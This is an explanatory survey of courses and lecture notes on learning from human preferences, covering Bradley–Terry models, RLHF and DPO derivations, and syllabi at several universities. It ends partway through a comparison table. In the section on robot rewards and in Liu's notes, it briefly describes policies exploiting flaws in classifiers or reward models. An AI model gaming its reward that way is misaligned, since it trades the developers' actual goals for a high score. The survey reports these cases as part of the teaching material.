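# University courses and open lecture notes on machine learning from human preferences

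## What it means to learn from human preferences, and who teaches it

Machine learning from human preferences is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns its objective from people's choices between alternatives. In most other branches, a programmer specifies the objective in advance, such as predicting the next word, winning a game or keeping the error small. Some objectives are hard to specify this way. In *Section 1*, the opening lecture of a Stanford University course on the subject, Koyejo gives the example of being funny. No one has a formula for it, but people can usually tell which of two jokes they like better. The most visible use of the approach is training chatbots, and Koyejo's other examples include recommender systems, robot control and personalised therapy.

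### From one choice to a number

Preference data are records of which of two or more alternatives a person chose or ranked higher. In *Lecture 8*, part of an online course on training language models, Lambert puts two short poems about an optimistic goldfish side by side and asks which is better, a question with no answer key. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT wrote them in February 2025 in response to the same request. One is in neat rhyming couplets and ends with an ocean in the fish's heart, while the other rhymes more loosely and jokes about the goldfish's three-second memory. If a reader picks the couplets, that choice, stored with the request and both poems, is one item of preference data.

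Developers collect choices of this sort partly because judging is easier than writing. A person who could not write either poem can still compare them. A single ranking can also supply many comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking produced between six and 36 pairs.

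To turn choices into something a computer can maximise, researchers assume that each alternative has a utility, a number for how much the person choosing values it. They can't observe utilities, so they infer them from choices, which they assume depend on utilities with some noise. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and error, call the quantity to maximise "reward", and Koyejo, in *Human Preference Models*, tells students to read "utility" in one literature as "reward" in the other.

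A choice model supplies the link between the hidden numbers and the visible picks: it is a formula giving the probability that a person picks each alternative from a set. The one that dominates this field is the Bradley–Terry model. For alternatives A and B with utilities u(A) and u(B), it reads

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B))),

where e is about 2.718. The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 as the utility gap grows. If the couplets beat the looser poem by a gap of 1, then e^−1 is about 0.37 and the probability of picking the couplets is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. A gap of 0 gives a coin toss, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Only the gap matters. Utilities of 101 and 100 predict exactly the same choices as utilities of 1 and 0, which is why Ouyang and colleagues had to fix a zero point by hand, shifting all their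 scores so that the answers their contractors had written averaged zero.

Real choosers disagree a good deal. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. That figure looks like the 0.73 above but measures something different. Two people who each pick the couplets with probability 0.73, independently, agree when both pick them or both pass them over, and that happens only about 61% of the time. For agreement to reach 72.6%, each person would need to pick the better answer about 84% of the time, which takes a utility gap of roughly 1.6. (This treats every pair as equally hard, which real pairs are not.)

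### From choices to a trained model

A policy is the rule, here usually a language model, that gives the probability of each response to a prompt. The reference policy is the starting model, and preference training penalises the policy for departing from it. Developers train a reward model on preference data to score responses. It is often a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

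Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, joins these parts together, and InstructGPT set the usual pattern.

1. People write good answers to sample prompts, and engineers train a general language model to imitate them. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts here and a team of about 40 contractors. The resulting model serves as the reference policy.
2. The model produces several answers to each of a new batch of prompts (33,000 for InstructGPT), people rank them, and engineers fit a reward model to the rankings. They adjust it until the gap between two scores matches, as nearly as possible, the odds that a person prefers one answer to the other. This is the Bradley–Terry formula at work.
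3. The policy answers further prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No human judges anything at this stage.

Stanford's *Glossary* describes the same method but leaves out the initial imitation stage and counts collecting comparisons as a separate step.

In the last step, the algorithm subtracts a penalty from each answer's score. The penalty is a constant, β, times the logarithm of how many times likelier the answer is under the current policy than under the reference policy. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely loses about 0.23. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The reward model is accurate only on text similar to what people compared, so its scores mean little when the policy produces very different text.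 Without the penalty, the policy may also end up repeating a single high-scoring answer.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, about 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to GPT-3's own. The reward models were only decent at predicting contractors' choices. In a test with contractors split into five groups, a reward model correctly predicted the choices of contractors whose data it was trained on 72.4% of the time and those of an unseen group 69.6% of the time, about as well as one contractor would predict another's.

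Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the preference data, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO still uses the reference policy, because an answer's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its likelihood under the trained policy to its likelihood under the reference policy. DPO fits these scores to people's choices with the Bradley–Terry formula.

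Companies now use other kinds of training alongside these methods to finish a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a book still being revised in September 2026, lists preference training as one of three kinds of work done after a model's initial training. Another is instruction tuning, the imitation stage described above. The third is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a mathematical answer or runs a test on a piece of code. Preference training covers what a program can't check, such as tone, clarity and how good a poem is.

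### The fields that studied choice first

Almost none of the mathematics in that pipeline's second step is new, and little of it came from computer science. The oldest strand is psychophysics, the measurement of sensation. Louis Thurstone, a psychologist in Chicago, published *A Law of Comparative Judgment* in 1927. Suppose an observer lifts two weights and says which is heavier. The sensation each weight produces varies from one trial to the next, so the observer is sometimes wrong, and the proportion of judgments going each way shows how far apart the two sensations are. The law was meant for one observer who compares a series of stimuli in pairs and may not call a tie. *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* then extended it from weights and line lengths to likes and dislikes, and presented this as a severe test of the law. Thurstone wrote that a single person would ideally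 judge each pair several hundred times. Modern preference data is not collected this way. Koyejo notes that most machine learning applications pool the choices of many people into one model, so a theory of how one person's judgments vary is now applied to a whole group.

The formula came from statistics, where it was discovered twice. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces it to Ernst Zermelo, who worked it out in 1928 to rate chess players. Little followed until 1952, when Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered the formula that now carries their names. (*Conclusion*, the closing chapter of Stanford's open text on the subject, wrongly attributes the chess application to the 1952 paper.) The model differs only slightly from Thurstone's, which uses the cumulative form of the bell curve instead of the logistic function.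 Hamilton and colleagues report that the two usually fit data about equally well.

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed an axiom that gives a reason to believe the formula. It says that when some options are removed from a set of any size, the probabilities of choosing the remaining ones keep the same proportions. If a diner picks soup half the time, salad 30% of the time and bread 20% of the time, then on a day without bread the diner should pick soup with probability 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. Applied to sets of two, the axiom yields the Bradley–Terry model. The axiom is a strong claim about how people choose, and critics of the model usually focus on it.

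Economists wanted to forecast people's choices. Daniel McFadden's 1974 work on discrete choice made utility depend on measurable features, such as the price and duration of a journey, plus a random part for everything the analyst cannot see. McFadden used such models to predict demand for the Bay Area Rapid Transit system before it was built, and received a Nobel prize in 2000. A reward model builds on this idea, using the text of an answer in place of fares and travel times. A history slide in Koyejo's lecture on choice models mistakenly gives Luce's 1959 book the title of McFadden's 1974 paper, but the reference list at the end is correct.

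All four fields ask how one person, or a crowd treated as one, chooses. Voting theory instead starts from people who want different things. Even if three voters each have sensible rankings, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for turning individual rankings of three or more alternatives into a group ranking can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. These results reached preference learning late, and the Stanford text devotes a chapter, *Aggregation*, to them.

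Machine learning's part of this history is short. Lambert starts it with TAMER, a system in which people scored a program's actions one by one. He then covers 2017 experiments by Paul Christiano and colleagues, who had people compare clips of a program playing Atari games, and ChatGPT, which came five years later.

### Courses, single lectures and industry guides

Three kinds of teaching material cover this subject, and they differ greatly in how much of the older work they include.

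A few universities give the subject a whole course. The clearest case is Stanford's *CS329H Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2026), which ran for eighteen sessions this autumn and drew on psychometrics, economics and ethics as well as computer science. In 2024, Stanford justified the course by arguing that separate subfields had largely reinvented one another's methods without noticing. The course's lecture notes grew into a free online textbook, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), by Sang Truong, Andreas Haupt and Sanmi Koyejo. The University of Massachusetts Amherst offers a related graduate course, *CS 690S* (2026), on aligning the behaviour of AI systems with human values.

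Far more students probably meet the subject in a single lecture of a broader course, where the lecturer has about an hour and has to get to the algorithms quickly. The University of Washington covers pairwise preferences, the reward model, RLHF and DPO in part of a general course on artificial intelligence. *Instructions and Alignment (II)* (O'Connor, 2025) covers RLHF and DPO in one session of a language-processing course, directly after a session on imitation training. Dan Jurafsky and James Martin's draft textbook on language processing, which is free on a Stanford website, likewise treats the two methods as a stage in building a chatbot.

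Industry guides are books, courses and tutorials written mainly to teach practitioners how to train language models on feedback. Lambert's book, which appeared in print in July 2026, is the fullest and comes with code, though Lambert says it is not a comprehensive textbook. Lambert has trained open models at the Allen Institute for AI and at Hugging Face, and writes for readers with entry-level experience who want to find a job or start a research project in the area. Guides and courses overlap somewhat. Lambert's lecture with the goldfish poems also covers Arrow's theorem, and the Stanford authors recommend a sequence of chapters for practitioners.

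All three sorts of material teach the Bradley–Terry formula, but they may not all teach what it leaves out. Suppose six people in ten pick the goldfish couplets. The model turns that into a utility gap of about 0.4, whether everyone leans slightly towards the couplets or six people love them and four cannot stand them. Someone who knows only the pipeline will fit the number without considering which case produced it. So it is worth comparing what courses, lectures and guides teach about choice models, elicitation (deciding whom to ask, and which comparisons to ask for) and aggregation (combining several people's preferences into one ranking, choice or policy), and whether the differences would change what a student goes on to build.

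## Courses devoted to preference learning: Stanford's CS329H, its open text and comparable graduate courses

Stanford has redesigned CS329H more than once since 2023. The course was close to a reading seminar in 2023, and by 2026 it was a lecture course with closed-book quizzes and oral exams. RLHF and DPO have never been more than a small part of it.

### From student notes to oral exams

In *Introduction*, Koyejo (2023) told that autumn's students that the course would focus on how to question people interactively so that a system learns better from them. Stanford scheduled 19 sessions. Three were ordinary lectures, students presented papers in seven, guests led eight (including a panel on psychology and marketing), and the last was a poster session. Lambert gave the only session on RLHF for language models. Two other guests, Vasilis Syrgkanis and Jason Hartline, lectured on mechanism design,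 the study of rules under which people do best by answering honestly. The additional reading for the lecture on choice models included the DPO paper, which was still a preprint.

Students also wrote notes on most sessions and put them through a small version of peer review. For the 2 October lecture on choice models, the notes were due two weeks after the lecture, feedback after three weeks, and a rebuttal after four.

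In 2024, Stanford replaced most of the student presentations with lectures. The course had an introduction, nine lectures, two student-led discussions, seven guest lectures and a project fair, and students did four homework assignments. One lecture covered voting theory, which had no session in 2023. The guests included Colin Megill of Polis, a tool for mapping the opinions of large groups. No session title that year included RLHF or DPO. Koyejo and Truong (2024) posted seven slide decks for *CS329H*, covering choice models, active learning, metric elicitation and ways of acting on comparisons, but none for the lectures on voting theory or mechanism design.

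The course very probably ran in 2025 as well, though the evidence is indirect. In May 2026, Stanford's catalogue listed it among Koyejo's current courses and marked it for the autumn, which would mean autumn 2025. Truong's Stanford page lists a teaching fellowship for the course from 2023 to 2026. The 2026 course also had seven guest lecturers, including Andreas Haupt, one of the textbook's three authors.

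### What the 2026 syllabus makes time for

Stanford divided most of the eighteen sessions, each 80 minutes long, into five units.

| Unit | Sessions | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Opening session | 1 | Introduction and motivation |
| Foundation | 3 | Choice data and the Bradley–Terry model; random utility models and their axioms; factor models |
| Learning | 6 | Fitting by maximum likelihood; Bayesian fitting and finetuning; Fisher information and experimental design; RLHF; DPO; active elicitation for language models |
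| Action | 3 | Assistance games; Thompson sampling; dueling bandits and preferential Bayesian optimisation |
| Inversion | 2 | Style control and surrogates; bounded rationality |
| Aggregation | 2 | The theorems of Gibbard–Satterthwaite and Arrow; fairness and information aggregation |
| Closing session | 1 | Summary and practical tips |

A factor model describes each person and each item by a few hidden numbers, so that two people can value the same item differently. Fisher information measures how much an answer should narrow down the unknown utilities. In an assistance game, a machine helps a person while inferring that person's goal. A dueling bandit is a program that repeatedly picks two options and learns only which one won. Style control means correcting for people's preference for features such as length or heavy formatting in answers. It belongs to "Inversion" because that unit is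 about inferring what people want from what they do.

RLHF first comes up in the eighth session, after six sessions on choice models, estimation and experimental design. One of those six covers maximum likelihood, the method engineers normally use to fit a reward model. The RLHF session can therefore treat the reward model as another choice model, with assumptions students have already seen.

The syllabus also gives more time to choosing what to ask people than to the standard ways of training on their answers. RLHF and DPO get one session each, while experimental design, active elicitation, Thompson sampling and dueling bandits, which all concern what to ask or try next, get four between them. This balance suits a course that Stanford describes as being about systems people use in general, with personalisation and assistance as applications alongside finetuning, though it might seem lopsided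 to someone interested only in the final stage of training chatbots.

The course spends two sessions on aggregation. One covers Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows roughly that with three or more options, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under any voting rule except dictatorship. The other covers fairness and the pooling of information, and includes a written quiz. This is more time than voting theory got in 2023, but still little for a subject with its own literature.

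### How Stanford tests students

A project makes up half of the 2026 grade. Students work alone, in pairs or in threes, and apply ideas from the course to a question they care about. A month before the end of term, they submit a three- or four-page pre-analysis plan covering the motivation, background from at least three papers, the methods and the proposed analysis. Experimental economists and psychologists write such plans to commit to an analysis before seeing any results. Stanford says it uses them to give students feedback before the most demanding work begins. The plan earns 30% of the project mark, the final paper 60% and the code 10%. These shares include 20% for formatting across the plan and the paper, the same as for the paper's results and discussion.

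The other half of the grade comes from supervised tests. Three 15-minute closed-book quizzes and two 12-minute oral exams count for 10% each. The 2026 grading scheme has no equivalent of the four homework assignments from 2024, so the project is the only graded work that requires students to fit a model to data.

Students also sit eight 15-minute interviews with an AI system, roughly one a week. These earn no marks, but a student who misses three loses half a letter grade, and one who misses five loses a full grade. Class attendance is also tracked from mid-October. Students upload a unique code from a ticket they get in class, and anyone with ten unexcused absences fails the course. Stanford does not use generative AI in grading. Students may use AI tools on the project if they submit three short statements on integrity, on how they used the tools and on the work's possible impact. A student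 who leaves one out loses 10% of the course grade.

Little of this testing covers the material on aggregation. The last written quiz was on 18 November, two days after the session on Arrow's theorem and the same day as the session on fairness. Second oral exams were on 5, 12 or 19 November, so only students examined on 19 November could be asked about either session. A student who wants to be examined properly on how to combine conflicting preferences has to choose the topic as a project, and Stanford lists it among the suggested directions.

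### The open textbook

Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* grew out of the notes from 2023 and 2024, according to its May 2025 preface, which acknowledges early contributions and feedback from 25 people. The home page divides the book into seven chapters in three parts. *Foundations* explains choice models, *Learning* how to fit them, *Elicitation* how to pick informative comparisons, and *Decisions* how to act while preferences are still uncertain. The last part contains *Aggregation*; *Whose?*, which covers whose preferences a system should learn from and how much weight each should get; and a *Conclusion*.

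Readers need the basics of statistics, linear algebra and machine learning, and some Python for the code examples. For those with gaps, the authors recommend four standard textbooks, including Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* as preparation for *Aggregation*. Each chapter has exercises at three levels of difficulty, questions for class discussion, quick self-checks and a lecture plan timed to the minute. Warning boxes mark the assumptions behind a method and the cases where it fails, and the authors ask instructors to treat them as core material. These boxes are one of the book's best features, because DPO tutorials seldom list the conditions under which DPO would give the wrong answer.

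Stanford's *Teaching Materials* adds slides for the introduction and for every chapter except the *Conclusion*. It also has four problem sets, on *Foundations*, *Learning*, *Elicitation* and *Decisions*. *Aggregation* and *Whose?* have no problem sets, so instructors who use these materials will need to write their own assignments on disagreement and fairness or take them from the chapters' exercises.

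Stanford suggests four routes through the book:

- Applied AI, for practitioners and early graduate courses: *Foundations*, *Learning* and *Decisions*.
- Discrete choice, for economists: a skim of *Foundations*, then *Learning* and *Decisions*.
- Deep learning: *Learning*, *Elicitation* and *Decisions*.
- Computation and society: *Foundations*, *Aggregation* and *Whose?*.

The authors say *Foundations* belongs to every route, although they leave it out of the one for deep learning. Three of the four routes skip both *Aggregation* and *Whose?*. The route for practitioners also skips *Elicitation*, so an engineer who follows it learns to fit a reward model and act on it but doesn't read the chapters on choosing comparisons and handling disagreement among the people answering. A team collecting its own preference data has to do both. The fourth route covers voting theorems and fairness but omits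 the chapter on estimating utilities. No route short of the whole book covers choice models, elicitation and aggregation together.

Even a ten-week course on the full book leaves little time for aggregation. Stanford suggests about two weeks each for *Foundations* and *Learning*, a week and a half for *Elicitation*, two and a half for *Decisions*, and one week each for *Aggregation* and *Whose?*. But its lecture plan for *Aggregation* calls for four 50-minute lectures and a discussion section. A week of CS329H has two 80-minute sessions, 40 minutes less than the lectures alone require. Instructors on a 15-week semester have more time.

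### Two arrangements of the chapters

The book is online in two chapter arrangements, and a reader could easily open either. The newer one follows the units of the 2026 course: *Foundations*, *Learning*, *Action*, *Inversion* and *Aggregation*. *Action* is the old *Decisions* chapter, retitled and placed where *Elicitation* used to be. Its overview still refers to an earlier, separate chapter on collecting data efficiently. That material seems to have moved into *Learning*, since the newer chapters' cross-references for active data collection lead there and the 2026 syllabus puts experimental design in its Learning unit.

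The chapter on whose preferences count has moved and changed its name, but its text has hardly changed. Stanford's June 2026 copy, titled *Whose?*, and its November copy, titled *Inversion*, have the same ten learning outcomes, the same plan for two lectures and a discussion, and the same running example, an AI assistant that helps researchers review conference papers. Both also have the same passage on the inversion problem, which is that what people do can be a poor guide to what they want. *Whose?* presented this as one of several arguments about fairness. The new title is misleading because most of the chapter is still about who benefits from each design choice.

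In 2026 the course's Inversion unit covered style control, surrogates (stand-ins for the thing one wants to measure) and bounded rationality, while fairness came under Aggregation. A student who reads the *Inversion* chapter to prepare for the class on style control will instead find learning outcomes about fairness, governance and auditing. The *Aggregation* chapter has its own section on the inversion problem, so it also partly follows the older organisation.

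Some chapter references are also out of date. Both copies refer to *Foundations* as the second chapter, though it comes first in both arrangements, so these references must date from a still earlier version. *Inversion* now comes before *Aggregation* but relies on Arrow's theorem as if the reader had already finished *Aggregation*. These problems don't make the explanations wrong, but a chapter number in a syllabus or citation may lead to the wrong chapter, and a newcomer reading in order will sometimes meet a result before its explanation.

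### What people outside Stanford can use

The textbook, its slides and its problem sets are free to anyone, as are the slide decks from 2024 and the reading lists from 2023. Stanford also publishes the 2026 schedule and the full grading rules. Enrolled students can watch lecture recordings on Canvas, the university's internal teaching site. Stanford admits auditors when there is space, but they need the instructor's approval to attend and to see the class materials.

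An outsider can therefore learn most of the technical content alone. The discussions, feedback on a project plan and oral exams depend on other people, so they are harder to get. The most recently added topics are also harder to study from outside, because the chapter named after the Inversion unit does not yet match what the unit teaches.

### UMass Amherst: from preferences to AI safety

Scott Niekum's graduate course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst was closer to CS329H when it began than it is now. *CS 690: Human-Centric Machine Learning* (2024) devoted seven of its 22 taught sessions to preferences and RLHF, including one each on models of human preference, better assumptions about how people behave, and fine-grained preferences. A separate session covered active reward learning, another term for elicitation.

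By spring 2026 the course was called AI Alignment and had 24 taught sessions. UMass Amherst kept four on preferences: two on RLHF methods, one on models of human preference and one on performance guarantees (proofs of how well a trained policy must do). The course no longer had sessions on active reward learning, fine-grained preferences or behavioural assumptions. Seven sessions at the end of term covered safety topics such as red teaming (attacking a model to find its faults), deception and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a network's internal workings). UMass Amherst's *Computer Science 690S* (2026) lists the course again for autumn 2026, but with the description from 2024, which includes preference elicitation, active learning and bounded rationality. None of these topics had its own session in the spring.

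Niekum's course at UMass should give students a better sense than CS329H of how a trained model can go wrong, but a weaker sense of how preference data can. The spring version spent six sessions on learning from demonstrations, where a system watches a person do a task and either copies the behaviour or infers the goal behind it. Stanford's course description mentions "imitation", but no CS329H session title does, and the course has no session on interpretability, red teaming or deception. CS329H instead teaches factor models, experimental design, bandits and voting theory. Neither version of Niekum's course has a session on combining the preferences of people who disagree.

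The change in Niekum's rules on AI tools may help explain why Stanford now relies on supervised tests. In 2024, UMass students could use ChatGPT only for background research. In 2026, they could use AI for everything except the in-class quizzes, which counted for 20% of the grade, up from nothing in 2024. Niekum says the short quizzes check that students have learned the basics, since AI is allowed everywhere else. Stanford made a similar move, from homework to quizzes and oral exams, but gives no reason for it. Natasha Jaques at the University of Washington instead forbade students to write assignments with AI and warned that near-identical generated summaries on a public forum "might be a little embarrassing".

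### Utah and Washington

Daniel Brown's *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment* (University of Utah, 2023) taught students how to do research as much as it taught them about preferences. It covered active learning, the learning of human intent and preferences, AI safety and algorithmic teaching, which is the study of how to choose examples so that a learner picks up an idea quickly. Each week students analysed papers in assigned roles. One acted as a peer reviewer, another as an archaeologist who placed the paper among earlier and later work, and others as a hacker or an industry practitioner. (Niekum used some of the same roles in 2024.) The role-based analyses and the final project each counted for 30% of the grade.

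Brown expected students to be able to compare reinforcement learning, imitation learning, planning and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from behaviour. CS329H has no session on algorithmic teaching. Utah's course description and stated goals don't include choice models or voting theory. A student could therefore finish the Utah course able to design and test a system that learns from people without having studied where the Bradley–Terry formula comes from.

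The University of Washington's course is instead about how an AI system learns when it shares its surroundings with other agents, human or artificial. In spring 2024 the course, *CSE 599J* (Social Reinforcement Learning), covered RLHF late in the term, with one topic on its history and another on recent developments. Jaques moved RLHF near the start of the autumn 2025 version, *CSE 599J1*, which opened with reinforcement learning for language models. The second week covered RLHF and personalised RLHF, which lets the learned objective differ from person to person. Later weeks covered inverse reinforcement learning, coordination between people and machines, and groups of agents that learn from one another.

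CS329H has nothing comparable on groups of learning agents. Its closest topic is assistance games, which involve one person and one machine. The Washington course, however, has no week on choice models, elicitation or voting theory. Personalised RLHF addresses only part of the problem that people want different things. It may be enough when each user can have a different answer, but a company that must choose one default for everybody still needs a way to combine preferences, as does a town using a system to rank spending proposals.

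The format of Jaques's course resembles that of CS329H in 2023. Students presented papers in about half the classes, and each student reviewed three classmates' projects. Jaques mentions that 55 students petitioned for a place in 2025.

### Courses on a single strand

Two other universities have each devoted a whole course to one part of the subject. The University of Illinois Chicago's *CS 594* (2025), taught by Aadirupa Saha, introduced the theory and algorithms of RLHF. Northwestern's *COMP_SCI 496*, run by Prof. Elkind, applies voting theory and related work to RLHF, a topic that CS329H covers in two sessions. Students study mostly conference papers from 2023 onwards, then carry out research that extends them. The course is open to doctoral students in computer science, and to others only with the instructor's permission.

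## Lectures on human feedback inside reinforcement learning and language courses

The courses described so far spend a whole term on preference learning or one part of it. General courses on reinforcement learning or language processing usually spend one to three lectures on it. In *Lecture 7* of Stanford's language-processing course CS224N, Yang (2026) planned 75 minutes on everything developers do to a language model after its initial training. Yang set aside 20 minutes for RLHF, 25 for DPO, and the last five for topics including the people who supply preference data and feedback from AI models.

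Stanford's reinforcement learning courses give the subject slightly more room. Stanford's *Conservative Offline RL and Reward Learning* (2025), a lecture for CS224R, covered reward learning alongside methods for learning from a fixed batch of old data. By spring 2026, according to Stanford's *CS 224R Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reward learning had its own lecture, one of 17. Two guest lectures on language models followed, one on preference optimisation by Archit Sharma, a co-inventor of DPO, and one on reasoning by Noam Brown. In CS234, the less applied of the two courses, Brunskill's *Policy Gradients and Imitation Learning* (2026) covered imitation learning and RLHF in one session, with DPO as a possible addition. This material could appear on the midterm exam, held at the next session.

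Lecturers on these courses borrow heavily from one another, so students in several courses can miss whatever a popular slide leaves out. Brunskill took the language-model slides from a CS224N lecture by Tatsu Hashimoto, and Sharma (2026) also built on CS224N slides in *The Post-Training Frontier*. The same competing summaries of a news story about a San Francisco earthquake appear in four Stanford courses. At the University of Washington, Krishna and Ma (2026) adapted *Lecture 18* from an RLHF lecture by Yejin Choi and others. O'Connor, who taught CS685 at UMass Amherst in autumn 2025, reproduces pages from Jurafsky and Martin's draft textbook.

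### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

Yang, Sharma, Brunskill and O'Connor present the same derivation, with small differences in notation. It uses a prompt x, a response A that a person chose, and a response B that the person rejected.

The derivation starts with the reward model, which gives each response a score r(x, y). Engineers adjust the model to minimise

−log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

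averaged over the preference data. Here σ is the logistic function, so σ of the gap is the Bradley–Terry probability of the choice the person actually made. If the model scores A higher by 1, the loss is 0.31. If it scores B higher by 1, the loss is 1.31.

Next comes the objective for the policy. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives response y, and π_ref(y|x) for the reference policy's probability. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

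E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over the policy's own responses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the same responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. (One version of this formula in the textbook pages that O'Connor reproduces leaves out the logarithm, a misprint that would confuse anyone who tried to follow the algebra.)

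The policy that maximises this objective has an exact formula:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The probability that π* gives each response is the reference policy's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then divided by Z(x), the sum of those products over every possible response, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Yang and Sharma state this result without proving it, but the proof is short. In terms of π*, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*.

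A small β turns modest differences in score into large differences in behaviour. The six-in-ten preference for the goldfish couplets gave a utility gap of about 0.4. Suppose a policy can write only those two poems and the reference policy writes each half the time. With β at 0.1, the best policy writes the couplets about 98% of the time.

Nobody can calculate Z(x) for a real language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens. The inventors of DPO got round this by solving the formula for the reward:

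r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Any policy can serve as a reward model, because the formula gives the reward for which that policy would be optimal. DPO replaces π* with the policy it is training.

Z(x) is still in the formula, but Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two scores. A and B answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) is the same in both scores and cancels. Substituting what remains into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

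−log σ(β log[π(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x)/π_ref(B|x)]).

Yang and Brunskill both tell students that the constant Z(x) cancels because the loss depends only on differences in reward. They could add that DPO therefore assumes people's choices depend on those differences. Thurstone's bell-curve model would also work, since it uses differences too. But if people rated each response out of ten and engineers fitted those ratings directly, Z(x) would remain in the loss.

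When β is 0.1, even a large change in the policy produces only a mild predicted preference. Suppose training has given the chosen response a log-ratio, log(π/π_ref), of +3 and the rejected one a log-ratio of −2. The chosen response is then about 20 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, and the rejected one about a seventh as likely. Multiplying the log-ratios by β gives scores of 0.3 and −0.2, a gap of 0.5. The predicted probability that a person prefers the chosen response is therefore σ(0.5), or about 0.62, up from 0.5 before training, when both log-ratios are zero.

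O'Connor's textbook pages give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for β. At 0.01, the same log-ratios give a probability of 0.51, and the difference between them would have to be ten times as large to reach 0.62. A smaller β therefore lets the policy drift further from the reference policy when fitting the same data.

The textbook also describes DPO as making preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, but the loss does not guarantee this. Log-ratios of −2 and −7 also give 0.62, so training can make both responses less likely as long as the rejected one's log-ratio falls further.

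### Robots first, or instructions first

Reinforcement learning lecturers tend to begin by asking where rewards come from. Unlike a computer game, a robot, a conversation or a self-driving car has no built-in score. Stanford's 2025 lecture for CS224R starts with goal classifiers. Engineers collect examples of success and failure, such as a pencil case that is or isn't behind a notebook, and train a classifier to tell them apart. Its output serves as the reward. However, the policy may find situations that the classifier has never seen and wrongly classifies as success. One remedy is to keep adding situations the policy reaches to the examples of failure. In a robot experiment that began with 50 demonstrations, direct imitation succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 62% for reinforcement learning with a classifier.

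Preferences come next because they don't require anyone to demonstrate success. A person compares two trajectories, which are records of the situations an agent encountered and the actions it took. The agent's total reward over each trajectory replaces utility in the Bradley–Terry formula. CS224R and CS234 use the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgments. Language models appear later, as another application.

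This order makes it easier to understand one reason for the KL penalty, which is that reward models are unreliable on unfamiliar text. In *6. Reward Learning*, a set of student notes on the CS224R material, Liu warns that the policy searches for responses the reward model overrates. Students who have just seen a robot fool a goal classifier will recognise the problem.

Brunskill compares methods by how much work they require from people. Imitation from a fixed set of demonstrations requires relatively little, but one mistake can take the policy into situations that no demonstration covered, where it makes more mistakes. With a 1% chance of a mistake at each of 100 steps, independent errors would average one in total, while Brunskill's rough calculation for imitation gives about 50. An expert could prevent this by labelling the right action along every path the policy takes, but would have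 to teach constantly. Brunskill suggests pairwise comparisons as a possible "sweet spot" between fixed demonstrations and constant teaching.

Lecturers in language courses instead start with the problem that a model completes text when the user wants it to follow an instruction. Training the model to imitate example answers helps, but Yang gives two reasons why this is not enough. Some requests, such as one for a story about a dog and her pet grasshopper, have no single right answer. Imitation training also penalises every wrong word equally, although calling the fantasy show *Avatar* an adventure is a smaller mistake than calling it a musical. Sharma adds that the answers people write for the model to imitate are often poor.

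Yang and Sharma then introduce comparisons to solve a measurement problem. In their example, a person scores each summary of the earthquake story, giving 8.0 to a good one and 1.2 to a bad one. Asking a person every time would be expensive, so a reward model is trained to predict the scores. People's scores are also inconsistent, so a third summary might get 4.1, 6.6 or 3.2. Comparisons can be more reliable, so engineers collect those instead. This is a good practical argument, but it assumes that each summary has a true score, which people measure imprecisely.

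The two kinds of course also differ in how much they teach about the training algorithm. CS224R and CS234 students have already had several lectures on reinforcement learning, whereas Yang has to introduce proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, in a few slides. He refers students to CS234 for a full treatment. PPO limits how much the policy changes in each update, typically by removing the incentive to raise or lower a response's probability by more than about 20%. This limit is easy to confuse with the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving too far in total from the reference policy.

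O'Connor points out two ways RLHF differs from ordinary reinforcement learning. The reward normally comes from the world, as when a program wins or loses a game, but in RLHF it comes from a model that approximates what people want. RLHF also adjusts a language model that is already good, while ordinary reinforcement learning usually starts from scratch.

### What the slides tell students about people

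The four courses with the fullest derivations treat the human side of preference data quite differently.

| Course | Bradley–Terry formula | Which comparisons to collect | Disagreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS224R (2025 and 2026) | Used for trajectories, then for responses | New comparisons during training | Preferences are unreliable; desired behaviours are hard to balance |
| CS234 (2026) | Transitive; many rewards can explain the same behaviour | Research on active learning cited | Three definitions of a winner, but no discussion of groups |
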